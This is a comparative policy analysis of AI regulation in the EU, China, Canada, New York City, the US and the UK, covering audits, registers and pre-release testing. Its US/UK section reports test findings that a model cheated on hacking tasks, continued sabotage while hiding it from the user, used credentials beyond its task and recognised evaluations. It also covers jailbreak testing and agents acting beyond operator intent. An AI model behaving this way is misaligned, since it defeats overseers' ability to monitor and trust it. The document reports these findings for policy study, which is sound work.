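The EU could treat a voice companion differently from a text one. The Act counts a system as emotion recognition if its purpose is to infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. A companion designed to detect sadness in the user's tone would probably be high-risk from December 2027. Unless the company had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it would need a certificate from a notified body, valid for at most four years. A text companion whose user types "I want to die" would still not need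 one, so the rule does a poor job of separating dangerous companions from harmless ones.

### Public order and individual rights

European rules are usually described as protecting individuals from faulty products, and Chinese rules as protecting public order. *EADC* (2026), which tests language models for compliance with both sets of rules, describes Chinese regulation as emphasising national security, public interests and public order. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* adds a political motive, which is that the Communist Party wants economic growth and social stability and believes stability requires control of information.

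This fits registration well, but it fits the rules on AI companions less well. A duty to respond to suicidal users protects those users, even if the government also has other aims. China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets people refuse purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Geopolitechs reports that algorithm audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms now require a human override, to prevent the exploitation of workers. Uber's drivers in Europe relied on data-protection law for much the same protection.

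The contrast between the EU and Chinese rules helps predict their gaps. An employer in China can use software to reject job applicants without registering it, because the public doesn't use it. In the EU, a chatbot can give millions of people a distorted account of an election without any authority testing its answers first, although many Europeans would consider such testing more dangerous than the chatbot. Only the EU's rules for the most capable models cover help with making a pathogen; its high-risk rules and China's registration tests do not.

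### Who does the testing

In both the EU and China, most of the evidence comes from the developer, and even a Chinese ethics committee usually works for the organisation whose project it reviews. State registration adds a second tester to this system.

Both sets of rules also rely on officially voluntary documents. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on reporting AI evaluations, predicted that companies would treat the EU's Code of Practice as binding because they couldn't be sure what else would satisfy the Act. Meta still refused to sign it. Pi and colleagues describe China's recommended safety standard as a de facto benchmark for registering large models. That standard is harder for companies to reject because they need the registration before they can launch.

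*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review of policy in several countries, finds that different institutions want similar things: clearer boundaries, explicit supervisory responsibilities and practical safety requirements. These similarities are real but too general to help a company decide whether one test report would satisfy both the EU and Chinese regulators. For a chatbot, one report almost certainly wouldn't, because the two regulators ask about different harms.

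### Calendars and registers

The EU and China both schedule some reviews (of the most capable models in the EU, and of ethics-reviewed projects in China) and require others only after a change. Under China's registration rules, according to Pi and colleagues, companies have ten working days to report changes to the information they filed. The deadline is short and clear, but it helps only if the filed information is detailed enough that an important update to the model would change it.

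Many of the scheduled reviews involve no new tests. China's yearly check of a companion service's report, for example, can't show that the chatbot has started responding badly to suicidal users since the last update. The Code's six-month update is more demanding.

The EU will publish more about high-risk systems than China does about registered systems. The EU database will be open to the public, except for entries on policing, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally. The EU is more secretive about the most capable models. The Commission must publish a list of them, but the full model reports stay with the AI Office.

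China's regulator publishes its lists of algorithms as Word files, with no search function and little beyond each algorithm's name, purpose and number. Pi and colleagues still compiled 5,822 algorithm filings from 3,787 organisations up to November 2025. This register covers much more than the list of generative AI services. They also found that DeepSeek first appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before its model became famous.

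Researchers disagree on what the register contains. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) reports that 64% of filings are recommendation algorithms and 12% are generative AI, while Pi and colleagues put generative AI at nearly 88%. The first figures probably come from an earlier period, since generative AI filings surged only from mid-2023. Relying on them would give the impression that the system mainly supervises video feeds, when most entries are now generative AI.

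### Is Chinese approval stricter in practice?

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) contrasts a precautionary EU with a "state-controlled" China. *EADC* says the Chinese system places more emphasis on flexibility and technological development. The rules can support both descriptions, because a state can control who may launch a chatbot and still run a quick and helpful approval process.

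Pi and colleagues make the best case that approval is strict. A company that doesn't complete its filing may be unable to launch and risks removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also treats assessment before release as a real review, which China could build on to cover more severe risks.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued instead that China's AI rules are strategically lenient, offer the public little protection and signal support for the industry. Her argument predates the 2025 testing standard and the companion rules, so parts of it are out of date, but Pi and colleagues supply newer evidence for it. Shenzhen offers companies up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm, which gives the city little reason to want registrations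 refused. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed filings. The 5,822 entries have averaged about 150 a month since the regulator began publishing them in August 2022.

China's approval process is probably stricter than the EU's rules about a public chatbot's political answers and about whether the chatbot may launch at all. There is little reason to think it is stricter about other harms. The refusal rate would help settle the question, but it is unpublished.

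### Do EU duties have more legal force?

On paper, the EU rules are stronger than China's. The AI Act is legislation that applies directly in every member state, whereas China's main AI rules are departmental measures. The maximum EU fine for a model provider with a turnover of €1 billion is €30 million, roughly a thousand times the maximum under China's companion rules.

Pi and colleagues caution against giving legal rank too much weight, because China's departmental rules are binding despite ranking low in the legal hierarchy. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national law for the first time on 1 January 2026, with provisions on ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. Rank still matters when a company wants to challenge a decision. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for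 the repeated consultations and tests that local offices carry out before registering a large model. A company that fails at that stage may struggle to show which rule the office broke.

The EU's law is stronger but has been slower to take effect. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described a choice between a "horizontal" law covering most uses of AI and "vertical" rules for particular applications. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends China's vertical approach as a fast response to concrete problems. China's companion rules went from draft to force in about seven months. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its high-risk rules will start about three and a half years later.

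The Chinese approach is fast, but it tends to reach a product only after the product has caused public concern. The EU included emergency-call software in its list without waiting for a scandal, but left out text companions. China also seems to be moving towards broader rules. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI* (2025) describes its approach as vertical but "going horizontal", and the 2026 ethics rules and the planned AI law support that view.

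## Canada and New York City: older mandates and their compliance record

The EU's high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet, so they have no compliance record. Canada has required federal departments to assess their decision-making software since April 2020, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under both mandates, the organisation that uses the software largely decides whether the rule applies to it.

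### Which Canadian systems need an assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or a work permit.

About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the Directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the guide, software counts as helping with a decision even if it only produces a summary or score that an officer sees while deciding, so a department can't escape the Directive by having an officer make the final decision. Simple rule-based software can also be covered. But software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age,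 is outside the Directive, and so are clerical tools and research projects. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt altogether because of the law that created it.

A department whose system is covered must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when design begins. Before launch, it must fill in the questionnaire again to check that the answers match the system it built, and publish the final version.

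### How the questionnaire produces a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

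Suppose a department builds software that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. The software scores 96 points for risk, and its mitigation score is close to the 80% threshold of 61.6 points.

| | Mitigation score of 61 | Mitigation score of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation points | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the risk score | None | 15% |
| Final score | 96 | 81.6 |
| Share of 169 | 56.8% | 48.3% |
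| Level | III | II |
| Must a person make the final decision? | Yes | No |

One extra point for mitigation therefore removes the duty to have a person decide. The deduction gives departments a reason to consult widely and check their data. But some points are for steps such as a privacy assessment, which doesn't make a wrongly refused benefit less harmful. The deduction can change the level of any system that scores between roughly 86 and 100 points for risk.

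The weights are also odd. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no other points, would get 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II, though in practice it would collect points elsewhere too. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department that knows little about its supplier's algorithm can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

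Departments use the deduction. In one assessment that the Government of Canada has published, which used an older version of the questionnaire, the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46. The system was at Level II.

### What each level requires

The table follows the 2023 text of the Directive, which the government amended in June 2025. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, still describes a final decision by a human as compulsory at the two highest levels.

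| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects of a decision | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Must a person make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who approves the release | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |
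| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |

Canada therefore requires both release approval and decision sign-off at the same threshold, whereas most of the EU and Chinese rules require no more than one of the two. Canada's training rule is more specific than the EU's, but neither sets a caseload or a minimum time per decision.

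The department chooses its peer reviewers, who may be academics, officials, researchers from outside organisations or a paid contractor. It must publish the review or a plain summary before launch, but the review doesn't have to be favourable for the system to launch. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

Departments must review and update the assessment on a schedule they set themselves, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that affect many people. According to the scope guide, an older system becomes subject to the Directive if a department starts using it on a new group of clients, but not if the only change is routine retraining that doesn't significantly affect how it works.

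The Directive sets very few specific requirements for Level I systems. Employment and Social Development Canada uses machine learning to find employment insurance cases where recalculating the claim would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give this system a risk score of 30, which puts it at Level I, so the Directive requires no peer review, no notice to claimants and no human decision. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, but a claimant who doesn't know that software set the file aside has no particular reason to ask.

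### How many Canadian assessments are public

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, found only 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, more than four years after the Directive became compulsory. There doesn't seem to be a newer public count.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production. That is seven times the number of assessments, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the register also includes translation tools, search engines and office chatbots that don't need an assessment.

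Missing assessments are harder to identify. The register has fields for a system's purpose, status, supplier and use of personal information, but Das and colleagues list no field for whether the department has done an assessment or why it considers itself exempt. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa notes that only some assessments are on the government's open data portal and suggests that the register link to them.

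The border agency's Fuzzy Search system flags high-risk travellers and goods, and uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The scope guide lists fuzzy matching for an officer as an example of what the Directive covers. But the agency might still be exempt, because the system dates from before April 2020 or because it counts as a national security system. So someone who found no assessment for it couldn't tell whether the agency had broken the rule.

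No independent auditor seems to have checked whether departments comply with the Directive. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Media room* lists dozens of audits between January 2024 and November 2026, and none of the headlines mentions the Directive or federal use of AI. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and can grant departments' requests for exceptions through a review board. Without an audit, nobody can say how many departments wrongly concluded that they needed no assessment.

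### New York City's annual bias audit

New York's Local Law 144 regulates private employers as well as city agencies. An employer can't use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

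The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The law relies on publicity, the risk of lawsuits and applicants' choices to push employers towards fairer tools. But applicants have little choice, because employers don't have to offer them a human review unless another law requires it.

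New York City's law requires an audit every year, a stricter schedule than the EU's rules, which set no expiry date for the self-assessment of hiring software. But the audit only measures differences between groups. It doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates or treats disabled or older applicants fairly.

The audit can also miss bias in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to merge data from different positions, and even different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

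| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Office job | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The merged audit shows perfect equality, although the tool strongly favours men for one job and women for the other.

### The employer decides how much the tool counts

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

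An employer that gives the software's score 41% of the weight, an interview 39% and a skills test 20% therefore needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, it doesn't need one, because the score no longer counts for more than the interview. The software and the applicants could be the same in both cases, and nobody outside the company can see the weights. Most recruiters probably don't use explicit weights at all, which makes the rule even harder to check.

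Canada avoids this problem by covering any score an officer sees. In the EU, a provider that exempts its hiring software under Article 6(3) will at least have to register it.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, also checking its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

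Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures. If only 14 of those 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, all of them complied. If 140 did, 90% of them broke the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be unaware of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor or be hiding a bad result. Some employers may have emailed notices or put the documents where the students didn't find them.

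The results also may not apply to shops or warehouses, because employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs. The students searched only a few months after enforcement began, and more employers may have complied since.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That is an effect of the law, but it doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased.

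The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started searching. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

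Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private, because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law could reduce this problem by protecting employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool, but applicants the tool had already rejected would lose some protection.

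### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, so the auditors tested whether complaints would reach it. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Even a working hotline would help only applicants who knew that an employer had used a tool, and they can't see the facts that determine whether the law covers it.

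The auditors also repeated the department's own review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible ones in the same material. These are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

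The Comptroller's results suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies isn't the only problem. In these 32 cases, the department already had material to check and still missed most of the possible problems. A clearer definition of a covered tool wouldn't fix that, though better checking of published audits would still miss employers that publish nothing.

### Do low numbers just reflect narrow rules?

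Low counts could mean that few systems need an assessment, which is quite plausible for Canada. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use and 21% use personal information. If the 160 systems in production use personal information at the same rate, about 34 do, which isn't far above the 22 assessments counted in 2024.

This is a very rough estimate. A quarter of the entries don't specify their data, and a system can affect a business's rights without using personal information. Internal use isn't a reliable exemption either, because the Directive now covers decisions about federal employees, such as software that screens job applicants. But the estimate suggests that dozens of assessments could be missing rather than hundreds, and some of the 34 may lawfully be exempt.

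Even full compliance would not show that the Directive works, because software outside its narrow scope could still harm people. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* reports that government reviewers criticised the limited scope in an unpublished report. The tax agency's tool for detecting fraudulent transactions, for example, is not covered, but it would be if an ordinary department used it.

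The narrow-scope explanation is weaker for New York. Many employers probably use hiring software as one factor among several, which the law allows without an audit. But the auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are direct evidence that some employers had covered tools and didn't comply, though how many is unknown.

The most useful fix for both mandates would be to make organisations declare their exemptions. A Canadian department could state in the register that a system needs no assessment because it only translates documents. A New York employer could file a statement that it uses a ranking tool but gives more weight to interviews. Some declarations could be false, but inspectors would know which companies to visit and would have a written record of what each company claimed. The drawback is that many organisations that follow the rules would have to fill in an extra form.

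*Null Compliance* recommends going further in New York by covering every tool that assigns applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer uses it. It also proposes collecting reports centrally in a standard format. The broader definition would solve more of the problem than a declaration would, because coverage would no longer depend on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. But it would also force employers to pay for audits of tools that barely influence their decisions.

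### Reforms since

Canada has changed its rules more than New York has. Amendments in April 2023 extended the Directive to internal services and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, required departments to publish assessments and peer-review findings before launch. The June 2025 amendments aimed to improve transparency, testing and monitoring and to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The questionnaire has also grown, from 85 questions (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) in an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to 106 in the current one. More detailed questions should produce better assessments, but they don't help when a department never completes the questionnaire.

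The AI register could help more with that. The government calls the first version a minimum viable product. It draws on existing sources, such as published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and the government plans to replace it with a regularly updated version.

New York City agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews could matter most, because an inspector has to learn how recruiters use a score before deciding whether the law covers it. But *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, so an employer that nobody has complained about might decline to be interviewed.

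New York City Council has not gone as far as the researchers proposed, but its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may lead to changes. The city has a similar problem with its own software. A state audit reported by City & State (2026) in August found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly or just using more AI.

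## United States and United Kingdom: government testing before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are public institutes that test AI models before release. Developers of the most capable models can decide whether to submit them for testing, because neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The institutes also cannot stop a release.

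### How the institutes get access

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and works through agreements with individual companies. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no schedule for repeat tests and no duty to publish results.

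Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, a kind of access that the EU's Code of Practice also describes for outside evaluators. A thorough assessment requires testing these versions to learn what the model can do and testing the public version to learn whether people can get around its safeguards.

AISI grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and also depends on companies' cooperation. In 2024 a parliamentary committee was worried by reports that the institute couldn't get some models before release, although companies had agreed at the summit to provide them (Computer Weekly). Access seems to have improved since. AISI has tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. CAISI had completed more than 40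 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models. The totals aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, and neither measures what the tests achieved.

### What AISI found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The company's safety report on the model, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), summarises AISI's tests of Sol, the most capable version. AISI examined whether Sol could hack into networks, whether it would sabotage safety research, and whether a monitor could catch it misbehaving.

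| AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking puzzles solved | 95.0% ± 9.8% | 85.0% ± 11.6% |
| Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Reached step 21 of 23 on a network with more defences | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Tried to cheat in hacking tests | 12% of samples | 15% of samples |
| Actively continued sabotage that had already begun | About 1% of runs | 1% of runs |

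AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it was already inside and had been told to attack. Real networks are usually larger and more complex than the ones in the test.

If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five successes about 7% of the time. Sol is probably better at this kind of attack, but ten attempts each are too few to measure by how much.

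The results also show that what testers can detect depends on the type of access they have. In 76% of the cases where Sol continued an act of sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its written reasoning but didn't mention it in its messages to the user. AISI could see this because it had Sol's full reasoning. A tester who received only the final messages could easily have missed it. AISI didn't have GPT-5.5's full reasoning, so comparisons between the two models on sabotage are less reliable.

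### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that sets up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he held back after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. Trump said at the time that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China (PBS).

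Under the order, officials develop classified tests of advanced hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The government can help choose those partners. The public release may come weeks after this early release to selected organisations.

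Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order sets a threshold for review, but reaching it doesn't make review compulsory.

Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training on the questions, whereas the provider of a Chinese chatbot can train on its own test bank. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers apparently wouldn't meet it, though CAISI could still test that model under its agreements.

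The framework for these reviews followed in August. A White House official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 10 September the White House still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". That seems reasonable, since the tests, the threshold and the results are all secret.

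### Two launches in the summer of 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Before launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests. Anthropic believes the directive was a response to a much narrower method, in which a user asks Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It says other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. The government's letter gave no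 details, so this account comes mainly from the company.

Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the directive (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Paubox reports that the models came back with new guardrails and with classifiers meant to block jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work with Anthropic during that time as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That description doesn't specify which test the model had to pass.

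The government intervened earlier with GPT-5.6. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to a US company before a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". About 20 partners got the model. CAISI then tested it further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

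Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given a green light. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official is right that the law requires no permission. But only 12 days before Altman told staff about the request, the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models off the market. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) notes that technology companies also want to keep their federal contracts. OpenAI could have refused, but at considerable risk. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to release approval without a statute, published criteria or a right of appeal.

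### Has testing made models safer?

There is decent evidence that testing changes models before release. The UK government says AISI's findings led to "tangible changes" in models. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talks with the US administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). But both had reason to speak well of the testing, since the UK government pays for AISI's work and OpenAI needed the administration's goodwill. Neither describes a specific flaw and how it was fixed, so outsiders can't check whether the changes were important.

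The GPT-5.6 card gives more detail about what testers found. In one AISI test with an impossible task, Sol used credentials to run code on an external service, which set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model, which shows that a finding doesn't have to lead to a fix. The release may well have been reasonable, since the credentials weren't sensitive and Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.5.

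Even a real fix may prevent less harm than one would expect, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose there are 40 ways around a model's safeguards and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

If testers discover 30 of them and the company blocks all 30, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Blocking three-quarters of the methods therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by only about half. If a rival's model can do the same job, the attacker can switch to it, and the fix prevents almost nothing. Anthropic made this argument about the method that led to the Fable directive.

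OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The figure covers the safeguards as a whole, and OpenAI did much of the work on them itself, so government testing explains at most part of the improvement. The figure also includes some harmless activity, since OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

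Testing the model again after the company's repairs would be a better measure. If AISI broke through the safeguards in 12 of 20 attempts before the repairs and 2 of 20 after, that would be good evidence that the repairs worked against AISI's methods. Finding out whether they reduced harm would also require tracking actual misuse after launch.

Testing can be useful even if developers don't change the model, because a hospital that improves its security in response to the results is still safer. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase in a year. Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, cites this finding in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament that also describes government spending on cyber defence.

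### Short access, private results and a dispute between allies

Thirty days is a short time to examine a model that can work on one task for days. OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to about 970 chips running continuously for a month. A public institute would struggle to match that, although its staff may think of attacks that the company's staff haven't. Some tests also produce unusable results. METR, an independent evaluator, detected so much cheating by Sol that it didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI saw signs of such recognition in 3.2% of Sol's samples in one sabotage evaluation and 9% in another.

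The public usually learns about government tests from the company whose model was tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on hacking tests by CAISI and by AISI. The corresponding part of the GPT-5.6 card includes AISI's results but none from CAISI, even though CAISI tested the model just before its wide release. There can be good reasons to leave results out, since a detailed account of how a model attacks networks might help attackers, but the pass mark and the overall result would reveal much less.

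The two governments now also compete for access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers, to make sure US systems were secure before the models were shared with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes this as a request that the US review come first. If that review took 30 days and the company launched on day 35, AISI would have five days to test the model before release. The request could also make American users less safe, because AISI's tests of Sol covered sabotage and monitoring as well as hacking.

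Testing has risks of its own. Over the summer, AI agents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic did things their operators hadn't intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that ordinary security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents at all three organisations. AISI stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A law that required more testing would also need to ensure that testers could contain the models.

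### Models that stay inside the company

A review tied to release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Staff might use such a model, with access to the company's servers, to write code, run experiments or train the next model. All the incidents Narayan described happened in testing or development, and some reached other organisations' systems.

This is a serious problem for any rule triggered by release. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous to sell, it may keep using it in-house without triggering a review. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and the June order lets developers consult the government about models still in development. The US government therefore has some access, but the company decides whether to ask. A trigger based on capability or on the start of internal use would address this risk better, though a regulator would need a way to learn that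 the model exists.

### Should testing be compulsory?

In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the case for compulsion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anything happens when AISI and the company disagree about a risk.

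The report identifies ten gaps in UK rules. They include the lack of legal powers to access models and restrict or halt their use, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and weak controls on models used internally before release. The committee also wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, because at present a company can read AISI's findings and make that decision itself.

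The events of 2026 support the committee's position on access, because a request from the White House may be enough to delay British testing and the UK has no legal power to insist on testing. The events also support the narrower argument that a government able to block a model should do so under known rules. US lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

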